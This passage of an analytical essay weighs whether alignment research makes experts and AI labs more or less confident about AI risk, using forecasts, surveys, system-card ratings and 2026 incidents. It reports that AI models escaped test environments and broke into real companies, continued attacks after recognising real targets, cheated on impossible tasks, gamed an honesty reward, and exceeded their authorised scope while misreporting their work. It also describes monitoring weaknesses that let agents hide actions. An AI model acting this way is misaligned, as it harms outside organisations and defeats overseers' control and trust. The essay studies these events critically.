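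The size of his revision gives some idea of how strong the evidence would have to be. Going from 45% to 6.5%, the midpoints of his two ranges, requires evidence that is about twelve times as likely if AI is safe as if it is not. Alfour's objection, in these terms, is that thoughtful answers are likely either way. Suppose a model that really understood goodness would impress Dalrymple 90% of the time, and one that only imitated admirable people would do so 60% of the time. If only the second kind is dangerous, a risk of 45% should fall to

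(0.45 × 0.6) / (0.45 × 0.6 + 0.55 × 0.9) = 0.27 / 0.765,

or about 35%. Dalrymple can reply that he has tested many models in many ways, and that some of them failed. But he has said that he cannot transfer his evidence to anyone else, which leaves an outside judge unable to work out how far the estimate should have moved.

### Garriga-Alonso's resignation

Adrià Garriga-Alonso changed his mind but gave no percentage. He told Transformer that he left his job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He had previously worked at Redwood Research and at FAR.AI, another AI safety organisation.

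His reasons came from experiments that others could examine. In one, a model acting as a stock trader broke the law under pressure, but almost never when its instructions strongly discouraged it. In another, researchers trained a model against a lie detector and cut its rate of lying from 25% to 5%. He had expected reinforcement learning to cause far more cheating than it did. He also noted that models' written reasoning had never revealed a plan to take over the world. He thinks no single new model will gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, so people can make mistakes and learn from them.

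Readers disputed Garriga-Alonso's description of current models as honest and well-meaning. One had asked ChatGPT for quotations from a long document it could not read properly, and it invented convincing ones. Garriga-Alonso tried the same task, got mixed results, and conceded that this had changed his mind a little. Another reader pointed to Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5, which had done so well in Leike's audits. When researchers gave the model impossible programming tasks and told it to report any that could not be done, it still cheated 35% of the time.

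An audit score and a cheating rate can both be accurate because they measure different behaviour. The dispute is over which is better evidence about a system that could do serious harm. Garriga-Alonso called the invented quotations a reliability problem, though he acknowledged that this kind of falsehood may be hard to remove. His critics think the behaviour looks like that of a system that has learned to please people when it cannot do what they asked.

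### Anthropic's risk ratings

Companies also state how risky they think their models are. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, rated overall alignment risk "very low". Its card for Opus 5.5, two months later, rated misalignment risk "low". If both ratings cover the same risk on the same scale, Anthropic became slightly more worried, which does not suggest growing complacency. Otherwise, the difference in wording may mean nothing.

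Even if a company rated risk on a consistent scale, its published ratings would reveal little about how good results affect its beliefs. Developers usually publish a system card when they release a model, so the public rarely sees a rating for a model that a company judged too dangerous to release. Most published ratings would therefore be reassuring even if the company's private judgements varied widely.

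A researcher can also rate a current model as low risk and still be greatly alarmed about the future. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reports that on 9 September 2026, after his colleague Jacob Coxon resigned in protest, Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. In a follow-up post, which appears in Newsbeast's *Οι προειδοποιήσεις για την εκτός ελέγχου ΑΙ* (2026), he cited Anthropic's latest risk report and said that the danger from today's models was low. He was worried about AI systems improving themselves, which he said was happening faster than the company had expected.

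*What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?* (Singh, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as believing that no laboratory had sufficiently solved alignment and monitoring. Such statements give no sign that alignment research has persuaded senior scientists at these companies that the problem is nearly over, though some may be more confident in private.

### What group surveys can add

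Individual cases attract attention because they are striking, so it helps to know what less famous people think. Before the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in the field, the organisers asked attendees how likely human extinction or permanent disempowerment was before 2100. In February, 59 people gave answers that the organisers had permission to publish. The median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%.

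The organisers had invited the attendees partly for their interest in such risks, and one critic complained that many of them also shared a particular set of ideas and had received reading material that promoted it. Their answers therefore cannot represent AI researchers in general. A single survey also cannot show whether alignment results had made anyone less worried.

Asking next year's attendees the same question would give only limited evidence of changed opinions, because different people may attend. Nine of the 59 put the risk at 70% or more. Suppose those nine averaged 80% and stayed away the following year, while everyone else returned with the same opinion. The mean would fall from 34% to about 26% without anyone changing their mind. People who become optimistic may also leave the field, as Garriga-Alonso did, which raises the average worry among those who remain.

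The summit survey also asked where more resources should go. Respondents leaned slightly towards spending less on the danger of a takeover by misaligned AI. Almost all of that lean came from people who expected advanced AI to arrive later, so it may not mean that good alignment results had made respondents less worried. Respondents may also have interpreted the question differently, with some assuming that spending more on one cause meant spending less on another and others wanting to expand everything.

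In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed people with training or experience in machine learning to see how their beliefs about risk relate to their knowledge. About a tenth of those invited responded, 111 in all. Many knew little about AI safety. For example, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had heard only the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as self-preservation. Respondents who knew the term better were less likely to think that warnings of catastrophe were overstated.

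The correlation was weak, at −0.23. If all 111 people answered both questions, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from −0.40 to −0.05. In another comparison, only 15% of those familiar with "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, thought that people could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others. But only about 26 people were familiar with the term, so the 15% represents about four people.

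Field suggests that some experts dismiss the danger because they have not read the research. An equally plausible explanation is that people who are already worried seek it out. Safety researchers made up 9% of the sample, and the interests that led them to this work probably explain both their knowledge and their concern. The result fits the idea that research raises alarm more than it reassures. However, someone can know the name of a problem without having heard of any progress on it, so the survey is weak evidence of how people respond to success.

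The same survey included a small experiment that comes closer. Participants rated nine statements about AI risk, read one of four texts chosen at random, and rated the statements again. Three of the texts were warnings about powerful technology. The fourth, which Field included as a neutral comparison, was a *WIRED* article about a new trick that could block the malicious use of AI. Participants given that article therefore read about a possible safety technique, although the study was not designed to test its effect.

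None of the texts changed opinions by a statistically significant amount. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, which would leave about 22 in each group. Even if people's first and second ratings had a correlation of 0.7, a study of that size could easily miss a difference between two groups smaller than about 0.6 standard deviations. The experiment still shows how investigators could measure a change in belief without relying on people to remember what they used to think.

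### How to test a change of mind

A good test would ask the same people both times. The question would also have to stay the same, which it rarely does in public statements about AI risk:

| Who and when | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Dalrymple, before January 2026 | 40–50% | AI causes human extinction |
| Dalrymple, January 2026 | 5–8% | AI causes human extinction, even if alignment research makes no more progress |
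| Dalrymple, July 2026 | Under 5% | "Doom", including through biological attacks, war and competition for farmland |
| Hubinger, early 2024 | 5–10%, 10–15% and 20–25% | A catastrophic problem from each of three sources |
| Hubinger, late 2025 | 1–5% | A catastrophic problem from training on text alone |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Over 10% | AI kills all humans within a decade |
| Summit attendees, February 2026 | 25% (median) | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 |

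Hubinger's figures of 1–5% and, less than a year later, more than 10% answer different questions, so they don't establish that his estimate rose. Dalrymple's definition matters even more. He told The Cognitive Revolution that the gradual disempowerment of biological humans was "one hundred percent inevitable" and not necessarily bad. If he had answered the summit's question, he might have given a figure close to 100% and looked like the most pessimistic person there.

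The time between the two estimates should be short. Leike's change of mind took months, during which his company released several models, its rivals improved theirs, and AI began to do much more of his team's work. Any of these could have affected his mood. If he had written down estimates the day before and the day after he saw the audit of Opus 4.5, the audit would be the obvious explanation for any difference.

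Investigators can also check whether revisions are predictable. If a forecaster puts a risk at 45% today but expects to put it at 30% next year, she already has a reason to lower it now. For an unbiased forecaster,

today's estimate = the average of the estimates she might hold next year, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is.

Her estimate can still change a lot. She just should not know in advance which way it will go.

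A large fall is therefore not suspicious by itself. Imagine 100 unbiased forecasters who all start at 45%, each judging a separate risk. Their average should stay near 45%. If 58 of them drop to 5%, the other 42 have to rise to 100% to balance them. The chance that an unbiased forecaster falls from 45% to 5% can thus be as high as

(1 − 0.45) / (1 − 0.05) = 0.58.

If a person's risk estimates are unbiased, an estimate of 75% has at most a 26% chance of ever falling to 5%. Dalrymple's estimate has fallen about that far since 2022, but a drop of this size could happen with or without bias.

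Repeated revisions in the same direction are more informative, but they are not always evidence of false confidence. If many people lower their risk estimates after one good result and then predictably lower them again, they may have been too slow to accept good news, or they may be influenced by their colleagues' mood. The pattern shows that at least some of the estimates are flawed, but not which ones. The claim that good results from prosaic work reassure people too much implies something more specific, which is that their estimates should on average rise again as they learn more.

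Some drift in estimates of extinction risk is also unrelated to bias, because forecasters can report a new estimate only if they are still alive. Suppose the risk of extinction before 2100 is 45%, including two percentage points in the next year. If the year passes safely and nothing else changes, the correct estimate falls to 0.43 / 0.98, or about 44%. Investigators would have to allow for this decline when they look for a trend.

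A proper test would need a group of people who gave estimates every few months for years, through both good and bad results. The number of separate results matters as much as the number of people, because fifty forecasters reacting to the same audit do not provide fifty independent pieces of evidence. The public statements fall far short of this. Leike gave no probabilities. Dalrymple is only one person, and the question he was answering changed. Hubinger gave a new figure for only one of his three dangers.

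Leike's record passes a simpler check. He became more worried when models misbehaved and less worried when they improved, and his optimistic essay reported that his team had made little progress on hard tasks without clear right answers. A person determined to find reassurance would probably have left that out. Dalrymple's record is less clear. He thought that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were steps in the wrong direction and that a later model, Fable 5, was back on track. His estimate was lower in July than in January, but it may have risen in between. Both men also made their statements before the public learned of the AI incidents of summer 2026, which would have been a useful test of whether bad news still made them more worried.

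### Whose beliefs changed

These cases give some support to the first link in the chain, that research changes what people believe about risk. Leike's is the clearest example for prosaic work, because he named the measurements that reassured him and said why. But he mainly advises, while the head of his company, Dario Amodei, decides on releases. Amodei has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Transformer. To tell whether the audits changed his estimate, an investigator would need his figure from before he saw them.

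Dalrymple's case fits neither charge well. He directed a £59 million programme and decided which research got money, so he counts as a decision-maker. If the hope of a future proof made people complacent, he should have been among the first to relax. Yet he still put the chance of extinction at 40–50% while running the programme, and the evidence he says changed his mind came from existing models. A minister who knew the programme only from a briefing might respond differently. The charge against prosaic work doesn't fit Dalrymple well either, since he relied on his own conversations and thinks tests miss what matters.

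Garriga-Alonso's resignation shows a change in belief leading to a decision, but the decision was about his own career and did not put any system into use. Resigning freed him to work on a more pressing problem if he was right, but deprived the field of a researcher it needed if he was wrong.

The second link, that the new belief is mistaken, needs different evidence. Leike and Hubinger work for the same company and have read each other's arguments, but they still disagree about how reassuring success with current models should be. At least one of them may be misjudging the evidence, but we can't tell which from their statements alone. Leike expects people to be able to build an automated researcher through small, checkable improvements to existing models, while Hubinger expects longer training on real-world tasks to produce systems that are better at hiding their faults. Tests of later models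 could count for or against either prediction.

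## Safety claims and forecasts checked against later events

Tests of later models can help settle disagreements like the one between Leike and Hubinger, but only if somebody made a claim beforehand that the tests could contradict. "Our model is safe" is too vague. A claim that outsiders can check specifies the model, its safeguards, the setting, the behaviour and a date. For example, a developer could estimate a 2% chance that a particular model, running with its normal safeguards, will break into another company's computers before the end of the year.

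Forecasters often score such claims with the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where an event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 90% scores

(0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens, and

(0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not.

Lower Brier scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. One bad score doesn't show that a forecaster was overconfident, because events with a 2% chance do happen. If a developer gave a 2% chance to each of fifty independent dangers, one failure would not be surprising. Five or more failures would be, because accurate forecasts would lead to that result less than once in 200 times. Even then, outsiders would need to ask what the developer knew, because evidence can also mislead a careful person.

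### What a clean test record allows

Developers report test results more often than probabilities. If a model passes *n* independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate is, with 95% confidence, no more than about 3/*n* (the rule of three). After 300 clean tests, that limit is about 1%. A model that fails 1% of the time has a 4.9% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of passing all 300, and it would fail about 10,000 times in a million uses.

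The limit holds only under conditions like those in the tests. Three hundred conversations without misbehaviour set no limit on how often a model might misbehave when it can run programs on a network. The tests must also be independent, because 300 rewordings of one scenario may teach a developer little more than the first. When Leike wrote that one kind of misbehaviour had fallen to "essentially 0", he left open how often it could still happen and what might happen in other circumstances.

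### The 2022 forecasting tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people estimated the dangers from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change and tried to persuade each other. The participants were 80 superforecasters, who had strong records on earlier questions, and 89 experts (*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*). The organisers now know the answers to 38 of the 172 questions and have published the scores in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

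Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual results on three benchmarks and in the International Mathematical Olympiad.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
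| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If we treat the Olympiad question as a simple yes or no, the superforecasters' Brier score is 0.95 and the experts' is 0.84. Lower is better, and a 50% forecast would have scored 0.25. However, the four results probably share a cause, which is that language models improved faster than people expected, so they are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones.

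The forecasters made the opposite mistake on climate technology, where they expected too much progress. Domain experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. These errors are relevant to the charge against moonshots because carbon removal is one of the promised remedies that McLaren and Markusson link to delay. However, two technologies are a small sample, and the errors don't show that any government postponed a precaution because of such hopes.

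Across all the scored questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individually they were no more accurate than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to beat the trend rule.

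The organisers also found almost no correlation between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100. So neither optimists nor pessimists can use these scores to show that their estimates deserve more trust. The finding also counts against the inference Ngo criticised, that Christiano's good predictions about AI progress were a reason to trust OpenAI. But 38 questions measure a person's skill only roughly, which would hide a weak correlation.

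The tournament tests forecasts of capability much better than forecasts of alignment. An olympiad has set problems, independent markers and a date. Researchers have no comparable test of whether a model will act as its developers intend when nobody can check its work. It is easy to see when a model fails to solve a problem, but a model that hides a fault may pass the test meant to reveal it. The most important forecasts are also about systems more capable than any that exist, and the worst of them predict human extinction, so nobody could check them if they came true.

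The next group of answers, due in 2030, will only partly help. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The answer may show another large error in forecasts of AI capability, but someone could correctly predict when AGI will arrive and still be wrong about whether it will be safe.

### The incidents of summer 2026

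A security breach in the summer of 2026 was an unplanned test of alignment claims. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, announced that an automated attack had breached its systems. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026). The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* identifies them as the recently released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model.

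OpenAI had removed the models' guardrails to test their hacking skills and had placed them in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The models escaped and broke into Hugging Face and other companies to steal the answers to one of the tests. Nobody had told them to do this, and OpenAI did not notice for several days.

The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, as described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In six runs, a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to a total of three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. Each model was doing a hacking exercise against an invented target and had been told that it had no internet access. It did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which ran the test environment. The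 models had their usual safety training, but not the filters and monitoring that Anthropic adds to publicly released models.

The models behaved differently once there were signs that the targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked one company in four runs. In all four, it eventually acknowledged in its written reasoning that the company was real, but continued anyway. Claude Mythos 5 wrote early in its run that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then concluded again that it was in a simulation. Its actions affected 15 outside systems. An internal research model also broke into a real company, but stopped when it found evidence that the target was unrelated to the exercise.

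Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If this were the true failure rate and the runs were independent, 300 tests would produce no failures almost 99% of the time. A developer would need about 70,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

The rate may also make the models look safer than they are, because many runs may never have led them to a real company. The failure rate could be much higher among runs that did. Opus 4.7's four runs also don't show that it always continues after recognising a real target, because Anthropic was looking for runs that ended in unauthorised access and would not have counted any in which the model stopped in time.

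### Whether the assurances covered the incidents

An incident contradicts an assurance only if the assurance applied to the same model, with the same safeguards, in the same kind of setting.

| Assurance | Incident | Same model? | Same safeguards? | Same setting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leike, January 2026: agentic misalignment near zero from Sonnet 4.5 on | Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 broke into real systems | No, both came later | Yes, he was describing trained models, and the safety training was on | No, he meant scenarios such as blackmail |
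| Opus 4.7 system card: "largely well-aligned and trustworthy" | Opus 4.7 continued attacking a company it had recognised as real | Yes | Yes, as a verdict on the trained model | Unclear, because the verdict is so general |
| Mythos 5 system card, June 2026: alignment risk "very low" | Mythos 5 affected 15 outside systems | Yes | Partly, because the rating also took account of monitoring | Doubtful, because the rating concerned more serious harms |
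| Leike, January 2026: GPT-5.2 about as aligned as Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model attacked Hugging Face | No | No, OpenAI had removed the guardrails | No |

Leike's claim in *Alignment is not solved* still holds as he stated it. His team had trained its models specifically against agentic misalignment, so the low score shows mainly that the training worked on its target. In the July runs, the models pursued the goal of the exercise much too persistently, but Anthropic found no sign that any model was pursuing a goal of its own. An executive who concluded from Leike's claim that Claude no longer did serious harm on its own initiative would have been wrong, but Leike hadn't written that.

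The assurance about Opus 4.7 comes closest to being contradicted. All Things How, a technology site, quotes the system card's verdict that the model was "largely well-aligned and trustworthy, though not fully ideal in its behavior". The same model continued an attack after identifying its target as a real company, but nobody can say how many such runs would make "largely" false. The card also reported that Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible programming tasks, or 12.5% when its instructions told it not to, so a careful reader already had reason to expect it to ignore some limits. If the attack came before the card, Anthropic had overlooked existing evidence, and the verdict can't be counted as a failed forecast.

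The detailed findings on Mythos 5 would have prepared a reader for the events of July better than the short rating of "very low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) warned that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that its internal states suggested it registered these actions as wrong. Outside testers had also found that when they started the model partway through an attempt to compromise research, it continued more often than earlier models had.

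That rating is almost impossible to score. Anthropic applied it to serious dangers, such as a model undermining research at another AI developer or decisions inside a government, and gave no probability. In the card as first published, the risk was "low" in the summary and "very low" in a later section. Anthropic changed the summary to "very low" sixteen days later. Outsiders comparing these words across models could easily mistake an editing error for a change in confidence.

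Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, since the models had false information about where they were. It also says that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour, but that claim is counterfactual. The false information explains why the models approached real companies, but not why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising one, and Anthropic concedes that the lengths Mythos 5 went to fell short of ideal behaviour. The Center for AI Safety treats the Hugging Face attack as a clear demonstration of misalignment. The case for misalignment is stronger there, because OpenAI's models broke out of their environment without any instruction to do so.

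The best-documented false belief in these events was that the test environment had no internet access. Anthropic and Irregular both believed this, and Anthropic ran the models without its usual filters because it assumed the environment would contain them. The false belief therefore affected a decision, and that decision added risk. But the charge of breeding false confidence, whether made against prosaic or fundamental research, also requires that an alignment result produced the belief, and this one came from a misunderstanding between the two companies.

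OpenAI's case offers even less support for the claim that prosaic work breeds false confidence. According to the Center for AI Safety, recent evaluations had suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol was particularly prone to cheating on tasks, so research had produced a warning, but OpenAI's leaders still seem to have been surprised. A spokesperson called the attack "an unprecedented incident" in Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), and Altman said it was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally". *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten that records Altman's remark, describes this reaction as hard to understand, since anyone familiar with writing on AI risk should have expected something similar.

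Altman's surprise is some evidence that he had thought such an attack unlikely, but people can also feel shaken by something they expected. It also doesn't show why he would have thought so. He responded in the right direction, telling an interviewer that society might need slower AI development to adapt. But a leader who had been too reassured by good test results could respond the same way, so investigators would still need Altman's estimate, from before the attack, of how likely one was.

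### Whether the tests measured alignment

Richard Ren and colleagues found in *Safetywashing* (2024) that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with a model's general capability. A developer can therefore report progress on safety after making a model more capable, without having done any work specific to safety. The improvement may be real, because a model that knows more makes fewer factual errors, but it gives little assurance about dangers that grow with capability.

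*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises a different concern about one of Anthropic's 2026 assessments. Its author praises the card's openness but thinks some of its verdicts are more confident than the methods justify. Monitoring a model's written reasoning misses anything the model doesn't write down. The card probably underestimates how often the model recognises a test. The AI systems that judge Claude come mostly from its own family, which makes a shared blind spot more likely. The author does not claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe, and it is not among the models Anthropic named in its July disclosure.

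In the July runs, Mythos 5 treated a real attack as harmless because it had concluded that its surroundings were simulated. The runs show that a model's belief that it is being tested can make its behaviour worse, whereas researchers usually worry that it will make behaviour better. If models learn that any action is acceptable in a hacking exercise, an exercise could exaggerate the harm they would do elsewhere, while a test of politeness or honesty could understate it. To correct a model's score, researchers therefore need to know both how often it suspects a test and how that suspicion changes its behaviour.

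Barak claimed in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* that alignment improves with capability, and later results have been mixed. In June 2026, three months after he made the claim, Anthropic described Mythos 5 as the most capable model it had trained but slightly less aligned than Mythos Preview. In July it reported that Claude Opus 5 had the best overall result so far on its automated audit, which fitted the claim better. Anthropic published this result on the same day that it finished identifying the runs in which older models had broken into real systems. One exception does not refute the trend Barak described, but it shows why leaders should not assume that the next model will be better aligned than the last.

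### Pessimists' forecasts

Safety researchers and policy analysts had warned for years about incidents like the attack on Hugging Face. These warnings deserve some credit, but most lacked a date or a probability. A warning that an AI system will one day attack a company can come true, but it has no deadline by which it could be proven wrong. Two pessimists could have given much the same general warning while putting the chance of such an attack by the end of 2026 at 30% and 90%. The second forecast would have received a far better Brier score.

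Some observers, including the economist Tyler Cowen, found the limited damage reassuring. The Astral Codex Ten post compares this to a cancer patient whose first symptom is a mild cough and who decides the disease must not be serious. A mild first case shows that a danger is real, but it is little evidence of how bad later cases will be if the danger grows. This is a fair objection to relaxing, but the pessimists still have to show separately that the danger will grow.

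Optimists say several older predictions have already failed, including the prediction that a highly capable AI system would ruthlessly pursue a single goal. Current models look more like a mixture of human characters, and the evidence so far supports the optimists. Anthropic saw no sign of unexpected coherent goals while training Mythos 5. Redwood Research considers current models seriously misaligned, but attributes much of their behaviour to a jumble of motives that led to good performance in training, rather than to deliberate sabotage.

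But the same pessimists argued that systems with almost any goal would tend to seek access and get round restrictions. OpenAI's models did this while trying to do well on a test. So far, the pessimists have been wrong about the kind of motive but right about some of the behaviour. They can reply that they were describing systems more capable than today's, trained for longer on real-world tasks. This may be true, but no result can count against their forecast until they say how capable those systems would have to be.

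The evidence on deception is also mixed, since models have shown ordinary deception, as pessimists expected, but not the lasting, coordinated kind that worries them most. Leike recalls that early versions of Claude Opus 4 set a record for deception, most of which Anthropic dealt with before release. Anthropic later reported rare cases in which earlier versions of Mythos Preview actively hid what they were doing. When it monitored Mythos 5 in internal use, it found no long-term strategic deception.

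A clean audit is only weak evidence against that last possibility. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is hiding a long-term plan, and that such a model would escape detection 90% of the time. If a model without such a plan always passes, a clean audit lowers the chance only to 0.18 / 0.98, or about 18%. The researcher still has good reason to worry, but cannot treat the clean audit as a sign that the model is skilled at hiding.

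The third disputed prediction is that AI would pass through the human range of ability almost at once, leaving people one chance to get alignment right. Progress has taken years, which fits Garriga-Alonso's view that people can learn from their mistakes. Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5 also support his view for now. The model scored 161.3 on the company's own capability index, compared with 158.9 for the best version of Mythos Preview. It was about as far above the older trend as its predecessor had been, so progress had not accelerated further.

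Pessimists answer that a model could cause a disaster without being able to seize power. If companies use it to design its successor, it could sabotage the research meant to keep the successor safe. They also argue that each generation may exceed the last by a larger margin, which would make supervision harder. Whether the margins are growing depends on the measure. The length of task that models can complete has grown exponentially, while indexes that work like chess ratings have risen in roughly a straight line. Until both sides agree on a measure, each can claim that its forecast was correct based on the same models.

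Some bad results surprised people on both sides. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave hostile and harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. They report that before publishing, they showed other researchers a list of possible findings with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real findings as highly surprising.

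Researchers should be asked for predictions before they see a result, because people who know a result tend to think they would have predicted it. A commenter under *It's really difficult to get AIs to be dishonest or evil* also lists emergent misalignment, cheating by coding models and models' awareness of tests as problems that surprised developers, and concludes that alignment is at least as hard as it seemed a year earlier. Surprise at one bad result does not show that researchers generally underestimate the chance of bad results, since Betley's team had a striking finding to publish. A fairer test would ask optimists and pessimists for percentages on many planned experiments, including those that later turned out well, and compare their Brier scores.

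## What laboratories did after safety findings

Outsiders do not know how likely Altman thought an attack like the one on Hugging Face was before it happened, but they can see what his company did afterward. Actions are often better evidence of belief than statements, because a company loses money by delaying a model but almost none by expressing concern. Actions are still hard to interpret. Suppose a laboratory head releases a model. If she would never release one that she thought had more than a 10% chance of causing serious harm, her estimate must be at most 10%. If she would accept up to 30% because a rival is about to launch, the same release shows only that her estimate is at most 30%. A delay is also ambiguous, because she may have become more worried about harm, or she may be as worried as before but afraid of a lawsuit.

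### OpenAI's pauses

Two findings led to OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026. One was the Hugging Face attack, and the other concerned Astra, a model then in development. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

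OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days later, describes the response. Immediately after the attack, the company stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. It said it wanted time to isolate its training environments, monitor more of the activity in them and gather stronger evidence that its models were aligned. It restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting the new requirements in place, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

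OpenAI admits that these measures brought "great cost and delays", and estimates that the new monitoring needs about a fifth as much computing power as the monitored models. A company that only wanted to look careful could have chosen less expensive measures.

But the leaders may not have changed their minds about alignment. Their models had broken into a partner's systems, law enforcement was involved, and a second attack would have been far harder to excuse. OpenAI's framework also committed it to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards, as Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* noted in July. That commitment is narrower than it sounds, since a company can specify a safeguard without solving the underlying problem. Some work on Astra continued throughout because it already met the new rules.

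The White House is another possible influence. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes an official who said that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about its plan to delay. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, saw the pause as a good sign and thinks laboratories should take as long as they need to meet reasonable safety standards. The same article warns that market pressure may not let them, and lists several people who had recently left OpenAI, including its head of safety systems. OpenAI therefore became more cautious while it was losing senior safety staff, so neither change is a good measure of the other.

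In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws the agents found, and resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked. The pause lasted 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the agents' findings included escapes from hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet, and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated.

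The reported fixes in September were about containment. Eleven days is enough time for engineers to seal an environment, but not to find out how a model would behave outside it. Some of the containment work also lacked outside confirmation. In a review earlier in the year, METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

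### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Later that month it scrapped the release of an update, GPT-6.1 Astra. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, cites a *New York Times* report that the update had not met safety standards. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) gives the company's own explanation that GPT-6.1 was not as good as OpenAI wanted at staying within its authorised scope or at telling users what work it had done.

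This is the clearest case of an alignment result stopping a product, because OpenAI cited the model's conduct, not an attack or a capability threshold. The commercial explanation is also strong. Businesses do not want to buy an agent that exceeds its instructions and misdescribes its work, so a leader who cared only about sales might have cancelled the release too. OpenAI could still sell GPT-6 Astra in the meantime, so losing this release cost it less than losing a new flagship would have.

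The cancellation is some evidence against the charge that good results on current models have left OpenAI's leaders unable to take bad ones seriously. At the start of September they had good reason to feel reassured. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date and described a new test based on the Hugging Face attack. Researchers gave models very hard hacking tasks and watched whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. On 9 September, six days after the release but before the cancellation, OpenAI added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that seeing no failures in such tests does not show that a model is reliable in other settings. Leaders who trusted Astra's clean record too much could have explained away poor results from its successor, but OpenAI's leaders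 did not.

### Anthropic's paused environments and dropped pledge

Anthropic held back some of its training both before and after it learned of its own incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the earlier steps, which came from routine monitoring. In February 2026, staff noticed that a model in training, Mythos Preview, was writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and adding many disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. They discarded three days of training and restarted from an earlier version. By spring, the company was producing training environments faster than it could check them, and it had accidentally trained on some models' written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide its thinking. In April, it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and found problems in more than a tenth of them.

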